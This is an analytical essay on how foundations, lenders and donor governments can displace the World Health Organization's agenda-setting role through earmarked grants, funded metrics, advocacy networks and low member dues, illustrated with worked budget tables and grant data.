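# How far well-funded outside actors can displace an intergovernmental body's agenda-setting role

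## What it means to set an international agenda, and to lose that role

An intergovernmental body, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), is an organisation whose member states make its decisions, directly or through representatives. Governments set up such bodies to deal with problems that cross borders. Part of the job is agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems receive attention, how people describe them and which remedies they consider. Foundations, development lenders, companies and individual governments have their own views on these questions, and some of them have far more money to spend than the body has. Displacement occurs when an outside actor takes over some or all of a body's agenda-setting. Most of the evidence about it comes from global health, where WHO has worked beside richer organisations for decades. Governments now face the same problem as they set up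 bodies for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

### Who decides in an intergovernmental body

Representatives of 61 states signed the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), which entered into force on 7 April 1948. Article 2 lists 22 functions for WHO, the first of which is to act as "the directing and co-ordinating authority on international health work". Three organs carry out the organization's work.

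The World Health Assembly consists of delegates from every member state. It meets once a year, and each state has one vote whatever its size or wealth. The Assembly determines policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General. Treaties and other important questions need a two-thirds majority. The Assembly elects 34 states to the Executive Board for three-year terms, and each designates one member, who should have technical qualifications in health. The Board prepares the agenda of the Assembly's meetings and submits a general programme of work for its approval. The Director-General and the staff, who make up the Secretariat, draft the budget and do the daily work. They may not seek or receive instructions from any government or outside authority.

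WHO's staff have more say over the agenda than this outline suggests. In *Who pays for cooperation in global health?*, Clinton and Sridhar (2017) compared WHO's finances and governance with those of three other health organisations. They point out that WHO's senior managers put proposals before the Board, which gives staff considerable power over the agenda even when they cannot fund what they propose.

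Under WHO's constitution, the Assembly may invite outside organisations to its meetings, but "without right of vote". The Assembly or the Board may accept a gift only if its conditions are acceptable to them and consistent with WHO's objective and policies. An outsider who wants to change what WHO does therefore needs the consent of somebody inside, or must bypass WHO. Both routes appear repeatedly in the cases.

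WHO never fully exercised its 1948 mandate, so the fair baseline for measuring its losses is what it actually did before a given outsider arrived. Moon, in *Global Health*, describes the field as a network in which WHO is the central node but has no power to command the others. WHO has been mainly a technical and advisory agency, active on the few issues where states supplied money and political backing, and it has seldom used its power to make rules.

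### What an agenda consists of

The political scientist John Kingdon defined a government's agenda as the list of problems to which officials, and the people close to them, are "paying some serious attention at any given time". Smith, Shiffman and colleagues (2021), in *The rise and fall of global health issues*, apply this definition to global health. This is awkward because, as *Cervical cancer and the global health agenda* explains, international policy has no bounded setting and the influential institutions change over time. In a state, by contrast, an observer knows to look at the legislature and the health ministry.

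Smith and colleagues deal with this by dividing the agenda into arenas. An arena is a group of institutions that give issues a particular kind of attention, and each arena can attend to only a limited number of issues at once. They use five: international aid, the pharmaceutical industry, scientific research, the news media and civil society. Researchers can count the money aid agencies give, the drug trials companies run and the column space editors provide. *Comparing priority received by global health issues* (Parashar, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) adds a sixth arena for interstate organisations, measured partly through resolutions of the World Health Assembly and the United Nations General Assembly.

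Parashar and colleagues then compared the priority given to tuberculosis, malaria, diarrhoeal diseases and dengue from 2000 to 2022. Diarrhoea caused the most illness and death throughout, yet spending on it and the number of clinical trials both fell. Tuberculosis and malaria ranked highest in most arenas for most of the period. Dengue ranked low overall, although drug companies' interest in it rose sharply. Priority differed between arenas and only occasionally followed the burden of disease.

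"The agenda" can therefore mean the body's own programme, which its members adopt, or the wider agenda of the field, which is spread over all these arenas. No body has ever controlled the whole of the wider agenda. Even in the decades of the malaria and smallpox eradication campaigns, when according to *The Global Health System* agenda-setting took place mainly at WHO and the UN children's fund UNICEF, national governments and a few foundations also took part. An outsider can reshape either agenda without changing the other.

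Setting an agenda involves framing issues as well as drawing attention to them. Framing means describing a problem in a way that favours some remedies over others; Gatti (2024), in *Contesting focality in global health governance*, defines it as presenting an issue from one perspective to the exclusion of others. For example, the remedy for diarrhoea in small children is cheap sachets and a delivery programme if the problem is described as a shortage of rehydration salts, but pipes, sewers and a public works budget if it is described as a lack of clean water. The disease is on the agenda either way, but whoever decides how to describe it also decides most of the spending. Framing also affects whether an issue gets attention in the first place. *Setting the global health agenda* argues that advocates improve an issue's chances by tying it to norms that governments already accept.

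### Dues, gifts and earmarks

Intergovernmental bodies are funded by assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are dues that each member state owes under a fixed formula. WHO's *Assessed contributions* explains that the United Nations calculates the scale for WHO, mainly from each country's gross domestic product, and that the Assembly approves it every two years. Voluntary contributions are additional money that states, foundations, companies and others choose to give. Donors earmark a contribution when they require the body to spend it on a named purpose.

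A hypothetical budget shows how earmarking can shift spending away from an assembly's priorities. A small health body plans to spend $100 million. Its assembly votes for $40 million on outbreak tracking, $30 million on clinics, $20 million on vaccination and $10 million on technical standards. Dues bring in $20 million and donors give $10 million without conditions, so the staff have $30 million to allocate freely. One government then gives $25 million for outbreak tracking only, and a foundation gives $45 million for vaccination only. The staff use the flexible money to fully fund outbreak tracking and standards, then put the remaining $5 million into clinics.

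| Programme ($ million) | Assembly's plan | Earmarked gifts | Flexible money | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak tracking | 40 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Clinics | 30 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Vaccination | 20 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Standards | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Vaccination gets more than twice the money the assembly planned, and clinics lose five-sixths of theirs. No delegate voted for either change, although the members' representatives accepted the gifts.

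If the foundation gives the same $45 million but earmarks only $20 million of it for vaccination, the staff have $55 million of flexible money. That is exactly what the other three programmes need, so all four programmes get what the assembly planned. The gift's effect on the budget therefore depends on how far the earmark exceeds what the members already wanted to spend on that purpose, and on how much flexible money the staff have to correct for it.

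WHO's real gifts are closer to the first version in one respect, since WHO classes 87% of the voluntary money it received in 2022–2023 as tightly earmarked. Graham argues in *Money and multilateralism* that reliance on restricted gifts has made the United Nations "increasingly bilateral". All members decide together how to spend their pooled dues, whereas an earmarked gift is in effect a contract between the body and one donor.

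### The status a body can lose

International relations scholars use the term "focal organisation" for the one that others in a field recognise as its leader. Earlier writers treated this leader as single and unchallenged, but Gatti thinks hardly any organisation fits that description. He instead defines a focal organisation as the one that others recognise as the principal actor in meeting, shaping and delivering on what its field expects. He identifies four features of this status.

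- It comes in degrees. WHO, for example, leads more clearly in general stewardship of the field than in developing new drugs and vaccines.
- It changes over time. The Food and Agriculture Organization led the field of hunger from the start, but in the 1970s it met so much criticism that two alternative forums came into being.
- It depends on the field. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was the leading institution for trade in goods, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development at first mattered more for trade in services.
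- Others can contest it. When a leading body fails to deliver what its field expects, rivals can claim its place; Gatti calls them institutional substitutes.

The claim that WHO "has lost its role" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it specifies the task, the period and the rival. A body can also have focal status without setting the agenda, or set the agenda without having focal status. Governments may still treat a body as the leader in its field while its programme follows its donors' wishes, or they may ignore one that still writes its own programme.

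### A scale of displacement

The four steps below are a measure for comparing the cases in later sections. They do not come from the literature, though Gatti's history of WHO and the World Bank contains examples of two of them.

| Step | What happens | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shifted priorities | The body's work moves towards a donor's priorities | Spending or staffing departs from the programme that members adopted, in the donor's direction and after the donor's money arrives |
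| 2. Rival venue | Another organisation takes decisions that fall within the body's remit | A specific decision that the body used to take, or tried to take, now comes from another board, and governments act on it |
| 3. Adopted framing | The body takes over the outsider's description of the problem | The body's own reports and resolutions replace their earlier terms, measures and remedies with ones that the outsider published first |
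| 4. Transferred mandate | Another organisation formally receives the task | A resolution, treaty or founding agreement assigns the task elsewhere |

The steps are ordered by how much of its agenda-setting role the body keeps. At step 1 it still sets the agenda, but under pressure. At step 2 others set the agenda, though the body can object and offer an alternative. At step 3 it has no alternative to offer, and at step 4 it has no formal standing on the matter. A body need not go through the steps in sequence, and it can be at step 3 on one issue and not on the scale at all on another.

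For step 3, Gatti's example is WHO's *World Health Report* of 2000, which closely followed the assumptions and logic of a 1993 World Bank report. For step 4, he describes how leadership on HIV/AIDS passed in the 1990s from a WHO programme to UNAIDS, a new joint United Nations programme. The AIDS case also shows the limits of the scale, because a mandate can move when its holder does badly, without any rich outsider taking it. UNAIDS was itself part of the UN system, and Moon attributes its creation partly to lost confidence in WHO's ability to lead. WHO kept its general mandate. Removing that would take an amendment to WHO's constitution, which two-thirds of the Assembly must adopt and two-thirds of the member states must then accept.

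A large donation alone is not evidence for any of the four steps. The donor may be paying for what the members wanted anyway, as in the invented budget, or adding new money for extra work without taking any from existing work. Clinton and Sridhar allow that donors' tighter control may have brought in funds that global health would not otherwise have received. Attention can also grow. Smith and colleagues compared 2019 with 2020 and found that even COVID-19 did not consistently push HIV/AIDS, diabetes or Alzheimer's disease down the agenda, and that attention to them rose in some arenas.

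Agreement between a donor and an organisation is also weak evidence of the donor's influence. The United States is the largest funder of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Clinton and Sridhar report a comparison of its published positions with the fund's decisions over the first 28 board meetings, in which there were few disagreements and no significant ones. Clinton and Sridhar suggest that close contact between American officials and the fund, or the fund's dependence on American money, might explain this. Most of the board may also have wanted the same things as the United States. Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which the donor and the members wanted different things and one of them got its way.

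### Who the outsiders are

"Outside" here means outside the body in question, so one intergovernmental body can be an outside actor to another. Five kinds of outside actor matter, and they have different means of influence.

A foundation gives away private money, answers to its own trustees, and exerts influence mainly through the conditions it attaches to its grants. The Rockefeller Foundation ran international health projects from 1913, long before WHO existed, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation is the largest private funder today.

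A lender such as the World Bank deals directly with governments that need to borrow, and can attach conditions to its loans. States own the Bank, but in its main lending arm their votes are weighted by capital. When Clinton and Sridhar wrote, the United States held 16.1% of the votes and most key decisions needed 85%, so it could block those decisions alone. At WHO, it has one vote, like every other member state.

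In a public-private partnership, governments, companies and foundations share the governing board. Examples are the Global Fund and Gavi, which finances vaccines for children in poor countries. A private donor can hold a voting seat on such a board, which it cannot do at WHO.

An industry group, which speaks for companies, may give a body little money and still have influence, because its members make the products or run the networks that the body would like to govern. WHO classifies business associations as private sector entities in its rules on outside engagement, which its member states adopted in May 2016. Foundations, academic institutions and non-governmental organisations have separate categories.

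The fifth kind is a state acting outside the body, which those rules do not cover because they concern only non-state actors. A government can vote in the Assembly in May and spend the rest of the year financing a rival. Moon describes the United States doing something close to this in the 1970s, when it began to support a larger health role for the World Bank, where its influence was more concentrated. States are easy to overlook as outsiders, but they are the richest. By Moon's figures, governments still supplied 73% of development aid for health in 2014, while foundations, charities and companies together supplied about 17%.

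### The question and three answers

There are three views on how far a well-funded outsider can move an intergovernmental body along the scale, and by what means. The first is that large funders take over the agenda, because a body that depends on conditional money ends up doing what its donors will pay for. The second is that governments give the agenda away by keeping dues low, earmarking their own gifts and setting up rival organisations that they can control more closely. The third is that the body keeps its authority, because outsiders still need the legitimacy, technical trust and near-universal membership that only it can offer.

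## The view that large funders take over the agenda

People who hold this view usually have the Gates Foundation in mind. *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* (de Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton, 2025) reports that the foundation gave away nearly $80 billion in its first 25 years, and that only the United States and Germany gave more development aid for health in 2024. Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of private influence on the United Nations, ranks the foundation first among WHO's donors for 2024–2025, with over $763 million, or about 13% of all voluntary contributions.

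On this view, member states adopt a broad programme for WHO but fund little of it. A donor picks the parts it likes and attaches conditions to its money, so WHO's hiring, planning and reporting centre on those parts. The same donor pays researchers to measure health problems, charities to campaign about them and newspapers to cover them, while its officials meet ministers in the countries that finance most aid. The historian Anne-Emanuelle Birn, who has compared the Gates Foundation with Rockefeller's, credits it with "an extraordinary capacity to marshal other donors to its efforts". Eventually, the argument goes, most people in the field describe health problems as the donor does.

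On this view, a large funder can take over the agenda without bribes or threats. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues borrow the political theorist David Grewal's idea that as a network of partners grows, one option comes to look like the consensus and the alternatives drop out. In global health, they call this option the "Gates approach", which means using new technology and private-sector methods against infectious diseases in the poorest countries.

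Critics object to the approach because they think it crowds out work on the social and economic causes of ill health. They also object to a private donor having so much say when neither voters nor member states can remove its trustees. Only the second objection is about displacement, because even a donor with excellent priorities would have taken the choice of priorities away from member states.

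### Grants with conditions

Funders' most direct channel of influence is the earmarked grant. The Gates Foundation's *World Health Organization* (2025), an entry in its grants database, records an October 2025 commitment of $18.65 million to WHO over 36 months for detecting and tracking public health threats. That is about 240 times the $77,608 the foundation committed a month later, over seven months, to help WHO bring countries together on primary health care.

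*Who's leading WHO?*, a paper by Jonathan Kennedy and Riddhi Thakrar published in *BMJ Global Health* in October 2025, offers broader evidence than these two grants. Kennedy and Thakrar searched the foundation's public records of more than 36,000 grants and identified all 640 made to WHO between 2000 and 2024, worth $5.5 billion. They sorted these by disease, health issue and activity. The table combines the BMJ Group's figures from the paper with those in *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.

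| Purpose of grants to WHO, 2000–2024 | $ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All infectious diseases | 4,500 | over 80% |
| Polio | 3,200 | almost 60% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | 2,900 | over 50% |
| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | 296.9 | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | 240.2 | 4.4% |
| Nutrition | 70.7 | 1.3% |
| Cervical cancer | 58.5 | 1.1% |
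| Smoking | 51.8 | 0.9% |
| Strengthening health systems | 37.4 | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | 11.8 | 0.2% |

The rows overlap, since a grant for polio vaccination can count towards each of the first three. Kennedy and Thakrar put non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and most cancers, at under 1% of the money. That figure seems to leave out cervical cancer and smoking, which together receive about 2%. Leaving out cervical cancer could be justified, because a virus causes nearly all cases and the grants mostly concern the vaccine against it. Even with both included, the share is very small for a group of diseases that causes 74% of deaths worldwide.

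Nearly all the foundation's money comes with conditions. In an earlier poster, Kennedy and Thakrar report that the foundation had earmarked every one of the 535 grants they studied from 1998 to 2022. WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) lists $320.9 million from the foundation. Of that, $202.0 million went to a fund mainly for polio, and none was listed under either heading for core money, which WHO can use more freely. The United Kingdom gave $239.6 million in the same year and put $189.3 million of it into WHO's most flexible account. A large donor can therefore support WHO without choosing its projects, but the foundation has decided against doing so.

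WHO's polio programme depends heavily on one such donor. The foundation supplied 56.5% of WHO's polio money in 2022 and 2023, according to CIDRAP, and WHO could hardly run the programme at that size without the foundation. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues also point to the staff and consultants whom the foundation places at WHO. These people can influence a draft policy before any delegate reads it.

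### How much a tenth of the income buys

The foundation provided 9.5% of WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023. Its spokesperson told CIDRAP that this was "a small share of WHO's overall funding". That is true, but critics compare the foundation's contribution with the money that WHO can spend as it chooses.

Suppose 90% of a body's income is voluntary and donors earmark 90% of that. Conditions then apply to 81% of all income (0.9 × 0.9). The body can freely allocate the remaining 19%, which consists of dues (10%) and unconditional gifts (9%). A donor who gives 9.5% of the body's income therefore controls half as much money as the body can freely allocate.

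If *v* is the voluntary share of income and *e* is the earmarked share of voluntary money, the free share of income is 1 − *ve*. Dividing the donor's share by the free share gives a rough measure of the donor's weight.

| Case | Voluntary share | Earmarked part of it | Free share of income | 9.5% donor relative to free money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 90% | 90% | 19% | 50% |
| Close to WHO's figures for 2022–2023 | 80% | 87% | 30.4% | 31% |
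| Dues raised to half of income | 50% | 87% | 56.5% | 17% |

The round numbers are close to those in Kennedy and Thakrar's paper, but they are a little harsh. WHO states that dues cover less than 20% of its total budget, so the free share in the second row is an upper limit. That share also includes gifts that donors tie only loosely to a theme, which made up 6% of voluntary money in those years. The third row is less realistic. Member states have agreed to raise dues to 50% of the core budget by 2030–2031, but the core budget covers only part of WHO's spending. Even within the core budget, WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) projected that highly earmarked gifts would supply 60% of the money.

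The ratio measures how hard it would be for the staff to correct for a donor, and does not mean that the donor controls half of the flexible money. In the round-number case, the staff could offset a single 9.5% donor who favored one set of priorities if the other earmarks fit the members' plan. Two more donors of the same size with the same priorities would bring the total to 28.5%, more than all the flexible money.

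An intergovernmental body also has to use its flexible money to pay for its buildings, lawyers and annual assembly, which few donors want to fund. If these costs took half of the 19%, the donor's contribution would equal the rest.

### Paying for the measurements

A donor can also influence an agenda by paying for the data that others use. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, produces the best-known estimates of how much illness and death each disease causes. It opened in 2007 with core funding mainly from the Gates Foundation, which committed another $279 million in 2017. Even the foundation's critics use the institute's data. For example, De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues took the foundation's rank among health donors from an IHME database.

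The institute's main unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. Researchers multiply the years people lived with a disease by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the years people lost by dying early. Suppose one disease kills 1,000 children who would each have lived another 80 years, for a total of 80,000 DALYs. A second disease gives 400,000 adults a year of pain with a weight of 0.2, which is also 80,000. If the researchers lower that weight to 0.1, the second total drops to 40,000, making the disease look half as important as the first even though patients' health has not changed.

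The estimates depend on choices that whoever pays for them might influence. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues summarise a broader criticism from earlier research, that the foundation's support for global metrics helps to favour technological remedies over social and economic ones, and worldwide figures over locally useful data. Measuring health in DALYs makes this easier, because a vaccine produces a visible drop in DALYs from one named disease, whereas a better-run health ministry produces small gains against every disease and has no separate entry in the estimates.

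The evidence for this channel is weaker than the evidence about grants. IHME's estimates, like WHO's, put non-communicable diseases far ahead of infections as a cause of death, which does not help the foundation justify its own grants. Parashar and colleagues found that priority only occasionally followed the burden of disease, which also limits how much influence the estimates can have. The World Bank's 1993 report ranked health problems in DALYs before the institute existed, so the foundation has paid to spread a framing that another outsider introduced.

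### Advocates, newsrooms and governments

The last two channels run through the member states. European governments give more than half of the world's official aid and also vote in the World Health Assembly. If an outsider persuades one of these governments, that government then argues for the outsider's preference in Geneva as its own national position.

De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues studied this in Britain, France and Germany. They used only public material: the foundation's website and staff profiles, records of ministers' meetings, lobbying registers, signed agreements and the foundation's grants database. They then looked more closely at 261 grants that the foundation labels as advocacy and policy, which it made to 114 organisations between 2007 and 2024.

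| | United Kingdom | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants to organisations based there, 1997–2024 | $3,552 million | $627 million | $577 million |
| Advocacy and policy grants, 2007–2024 | $267 million | $33 million | $81 million |
| Main advocacy partner | Save the Children: $59 million since 2011 | Focus 2030: at least $1 million a year since 2018 | DSW: $46 million since 2009 |
| Contact with government | 37 meetings with ministers or top civil servants, 2020–2023 | At least 16 meetings with presidents and ministers, 2010–2023 | €4.1 million declared for lobbying in 2023; 26 accredited staff |

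The paper puts the advocacy grants at over $400 million in total, but its figures for the three countries add up to $381 million. Both totals are probably too low, because some money reaches Europe through organisations based elsewhere. The ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, for example, received more than $258 million at its Washington headquarters and passes funds to its European offices.

The foundation opened a London office in 2010 and a Berlin office in 2018, and has representatives in Paris, Brussels and Stockholm. Eight of its 37 British meetings were with the prime minister of the day. It also met members of the European Commission 98 times between 2015 and June 2024. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues call this "network diplomacy" because it resembles how a foreign ministry cultivates ministers, journalists and campaigners at the same time.

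Some of the campaigners depend heavily on the foundation. Focus 2030, a French group that promotes the UN's development goals, gets more than 90% of its budget from it. DSW, a German foundation that works on sexual and reproductive health, got more than a quarter of its 2021 budget from the same funder, whose Berlin office director sits on DSW's board of trustees. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* describes the funder's policy on such overlaps, under which an employee should disclose the post, stay out of the grant decision and give no help with the application. The policy addresses favouritism in a single grant, but not the risk that a minister who hears the same advice from the funder and from a charity it largely funds may count this as two opinions.

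Media companies in the three countries received a combined $35 million for reporting on development and health. *The Guardian* received the most, $12 million, followed by *Le Monde*, *The Daily Telegraph* and *Der Spiegel*. The stated purposes of the advocacy grants are mostly vague, such as raising awareness of global health, but a few are more specific. ODI, a British think tank, received $12 million in two grants to find and publicise success stories in development, and other grants were openly meant to shape the agendas of G7 and G20 summits.

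These records show access but contain little about influence. Nobody outside the 37 meetings knows what the foundation asked for, or whether a minister did anything differently afterwards. Jeff Raikes, then the foundation's chief executive, told a British parliamentary committee in 2011 that "sometimes it is hard to say who influenced whom". De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues quote him and accept the difficulty, adding that European governments were willing partners who already liked business methods in aid and enjoyed the publicity that came with Bill Gates.

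There is also some evidence of failure. One stated purpose of the advocacy grants is to increase support for official aid, but those grants and meetings did not prevent many of the largest donor governments from cutting their aid budgets sharply since 2023. The foundation may be better at steering money within an aid budget than at defending the budget's size, and its influence on WHO's agenda would depend mainly on its ability to steer money.

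Interviews might settle some of this, but on-the-record interviews are hard to get. Researchers use the term "Bill Chill" for a reluctance to criticise a funder on whom one's next grant may depend. For its study *The Gates Foundation*, Global Health Watch interviewed 21 health experts, all of whom asked for anonymity or preferred to speak off the record. This reluctance is a reason to expect that some evidence of pressure never comes out, but it also makes the claim harder to test, because critics can use it to explain any lack of evidence.

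### Whether the money led or followed

The polio money is the best-documented part of the case, but it went to a goal that member states had chosen years before the Gates Foundation existed. In May 1988 the World Health Assembly committed WHO to eradicating polio worldwide. The foundation dates from 2000, and its grant records go back only to 1994. Nearly 60% of what it gave WHO went to polio eradication. Much of the other vaccine money also supported an existing goal, because WHO has run a programme to extend childhood vaccination since 1974. On this reading, the foundation paid for the members' agenda, as the donor did in the second version of the invented budget.

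Critics can reply that an assembly gives up almost nothing by adopting a goal. The Assembly endorsed primary health care for all in the 1970s and a global action plan on non-communicable diseases in 2013, and neither attracted much of the foundation's money. If members adopt ten goals but their dues pay for only two, whoever funds a third decides which of the other eight goes ahead. Kennedy and Thakrar call the result a "pocket of poverty", an area of WHO's budget that neither the foundation nor any other big donor wants to support.

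The Gates Foundation's other grants support this reply because they show the same preferences. McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009), in *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, counted 1,094 grants worth $8.95 billion between 1998 and 2007, with 65% of the money going to 20 organisations. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* reports that more than 97% of the foundation's money goes to infectious diseases. The foundation favours these diseases whichever organisation it funds, so it brought that preference to WHO and chose goals that matched it from the long list in WHO's programme of work.

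Donor money can also keep a goal on the agenda. The Assembly's original deadline for eradicating polio was 2000, and the campaign is still running. The Gates Foundation's *Annual report 2025* lists $749 million for polio in that year across all recipients, against $474 million for other immunisation. If member states had been paying for most of the campaign from their dues, they would have had to ask at each budget whether eliminating the last few cases was worth more than the many clinics the same money could fund. A donor that covers over half the cost makes that question much less pressing. This form of agenda-setting is hard to see in the records because it consists of a debate that the members did not need to have.

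Outsiders also influenced the 1988 decision. Rotary International, a worldwide network of service clubs, had launched a campaign to raise money for polio vaccination in 1985. The Gates Foundation did not put polio on WHO's agenda, because it did not yet exist in 1988, but another outsider may have helped to do so.

The objection therefore refutes the strongest version of the first view, that the foundation writes WHO's goals, but not the narrower claim that the foundation strongly affects how much WHO does about each goal. That influence would count as step 1 on the scale of displacement only if WHO's spending departed from the programme that members adopted. Kennedy and Thakrar's count cannot establish such a departure by itself, because it covers one donor's grants and not all of WHO's spending. They concede that the foundation's neglect of health systems does no harm where other funders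 step in. They also hold the member states responsible for leaving WHO so short of dues.

### What a better study would need

To tell whether a donor leads or follows WHO's agenda, a researcher would need the Assembly's planned spending, the donor's grants, and the spending from all other sources for every goal in WHO's programme, over several budgets. The last figure is the most informative. If members plan to spend $100 million on a goal, other sources provide $80 million, and a foundation then offers $50 million, the offer exceeds the shortfall by $30 million.

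- If the other sources stay at $80 million, the total rises to $130 million. The goal gets more than the members planned, but nothing else has lost money.
- If they fall to $50 million, the total is the planned $100 million. The foundation has relieved other funders, who can spend their $30 million elsewhere.
- If they rise to $100 million, the total is $150 million. The foundation has drawn in other people's money, as Birn believes it does, and the researcher should look for goals that lost $20 million at the same time.

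Only the third pattern, together with losses elsewhere, would show that the foundation shifted priorities through more than its own spending. Kennedy and Thakrar's data are consistent with all three patterns.

Timing would still be a problem, because a donor may give to programmes that WHO was about to expand anyway. The researcher would want a change in the donor's giving that had nothing to do with WHO. One candidate is Warren Buffett's 2006 pledge of shares to the Gates Foundation, which greatly increased what the foundation could spend for reasons unconnected with any health programme. If WHO's work moved towards the foundation's interests soon afterwards, and moved less on goals of equal rank that the foundation ignored, that would be good evidence that the money caused the change.

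The planned figures also need checking, because WHO's staff write the draft budget knowing which donors are likely to pay for what. If they have already fitted the plan to a donor's preferences, the donor's grants will match it, and the comparison will wrongly suggest that the grants followed the plan. Early drafts and the correspondence behind each grant would show who first proposed the work.

The United States' withdrawal from WHO, announced in January 2025 to take effect a year later, is another test of this view. CIDRAP reports that WHO cut its 2026–2027 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Undark (2025) reports that the Gates Foundation was poised to become the chief funder, although the foundation stressed that it could not fill the gap. Some WHO programmes had never depended on American money. If programmes funded by a foundation kept their budgets while others that the members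 had ranked just as highly lost theirs, the donors' preferences would have decided where the cuts fell.

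## The view that governments give the agenda away

Kennedy and Thakrar blame WHO's dependence on the Gates Foundation mainly on its member states. In a BMJ Group press release (2025), they argue that governments have failed for four decades to raise dues to match WHO's needs. The foundation's spokesperson similarly told CIDRAP that governments have the primary responsibility to fund and lead WHO.

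Governments founded WHO, set its membership dues and provide most of its voluntary contributions. A foundation that pays for half of the polio programme may therefore only be filling a funding gap that governments left. Some scholars go further and argue that the richest governments left the gap on purpose, because low dues make WHO depend on voluntary contributions, which let these governments steer an organisation whose assembly they cannot control.

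### How a minority of payers gets round the vote

For 2022–2023, the United States owed WHO $219.3 million in dues and Belize owed $9,970, according to *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023), a study of WHO's accounts. Each had one vote in the Assembly. A government that pays 22,000 times as much as another has an obvious reason to look for a way of giving that gives it more influence. It can keep dues low and fund projects it chooses within WHO, or it can give to an organisation where donors hold more of the votes.

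Suppose a body has 100 member states and an annual budget of $100 million, all from dues. Ten rich states owe 70% of the dues but have only ten votes. The members then cut dues by 80%, and the rich states put everything they save into earmarked gifts.

| $ million | High dues | Low dues |
|---|---|---|
| Rich states' dues | 70 | 14 |
| Other states' dues | 30 | 6 |
| Rich states' earmarked gifts | 0 | 56 |
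| Total budget | 100 | 76 |
| Part that the assembly allocates | 100 | 20 |

The rich states pay $70 million whether dues are high or low. The other 90 states can outvote them on how to spend all of it if dues are high, but if dues are low, the rich states alone decide how to spend $56 million, or 74% of the budget. Low dues save the other states $24 million, which may be why a majority would vote for low dues even though it would lose control of most of the budget.

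In *Trojan Multilateralism*, Sridhar and Woods (2013) named the practice of steering a body through gifts after the Trojan horse. The money looks multilateral because it passes through WHO, but it serves one government's goals. Voluntary contributions rose from 48.8% of WHO's budget in 1998–1999 to 77.3% in 2008–2009. In 2007 the largest sources were the United States and the United Kingdom, each giving about twice as much as the Gates Foundation.

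Sridhar and Woods also compared what WHO's members' dues and voluntary contributions paid for in 2008–2009. WHO spent 25% of its regular budget, which is funded by dues, on infectious diseases and 8% on non-communicable diseases, or about three to one. For voluntary money, the shares were 60% and 3.9%, or about fifteen to one. This is better evidence of shifted priorities than a count of one donor's grants because it covers all the money, but it probably overstates the difference between donors and members. Clinton and Sridhar point out that WHO uses its dues partly for programmes that might not attract other funding, so spending from dues would lean towards diseases that donors neglect even if donors and members had the same priorities.

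Sridhar and Woods do not claim that donors have full control. WHO's staff know more about its work than any one government does, which gives them some freedom. The Director-General appoints WHO's expert panels, which report to management. WHO's six regions also elect their own directors, who control hiring there, so a donor has trouble following its money from Geneva to a country office.

Wenham and Davies (2023), in *What's the ideal World Health Organization (WHO)?*, question whether rich states are as weak in the Assembly as the vote count suggests. Delegates often settle decisions beforehand, at the Executive Board or in the corridors, where states with more money and technical staff have an advantage. Wenham and Davies nevertheless share the view that governments are responsible for WHO's weakness, arguing that states designed the limits on its funding and powers, show little interest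 in removing them, and find it useful to have an organisation to blame when health policy fails.

### How dues fell behind gifts

According to WHO's *Rationale for an increase in assessed contributions* (2022), member states' dues paid for most of its budget of about $15 million in 1948. People's Health Movement (2018), a network of health activists, reports that dues still supplied $75 million of $100 million in 1971. Most of the rest came from other UN agencies.

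In 1980 the Assembly voted to freeze dues in real terms from the 1982–1983 budget, adjusting them only for inflation and exchange rates. In 1993 it dropped the inflation adjustment. The states that owed little had enough votes to stop these decisions but did not. One reason may be that WHO cannot force anyone to pay. Its harshest penalty is to suspend a state's vote, which it rarely does, and Clinton and Sridhar report that it collected only 86% of its dues in 2014.

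| Budget period | Dues as a share | Measured against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 75% | Budget of $100 million | People's Health Movement |
| 1986–1987 | 55% | Dues and other contributions, $980 million | People's Health Movement |
| 1998–1999 | 51% | Budget of $1.6 billion | Sridhar and Woods |
| 2008–2009 | 23% | Budget of $4.2 billion | Sridhar and Woods |
| 2020–2021 | 16% | Approved budget of $5.8 billion | WHO |
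| 2020–2021 | 12% | Money received for the budget, $8.0 billion | Iwunna and colleagues |

The two figures for 2020–2021 use the same dues, about $950 million, but divide them by different totals. WHO uses the budget that the Assembly approved before the period began. Iwunna and colleagues use the money that eventually arrived, which was $2.2 billion more, largely because of COVID-19. Kennedy and Thakrar's figure of about 10% is a share of WHO's revenue. The money received is a better measure of how much of WHO's work members controlled than the approved budget, which better reflects what they planned.

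The freeze on dues explains less of this decline than critics tend to suggest. Dues were about $840 million in 1998–1999 and rose slightly in cash terms over the next two decades. If they had grown by 2% a year to keep up with prices, they would have reached $1.3 billion by 2020–2021, or 16% of the money received instead of 12%. Most of the decline came from the growth of gifts. To keep dues at their old share, governments would have had to put most of the new money for global health into them, which they chose not to do.

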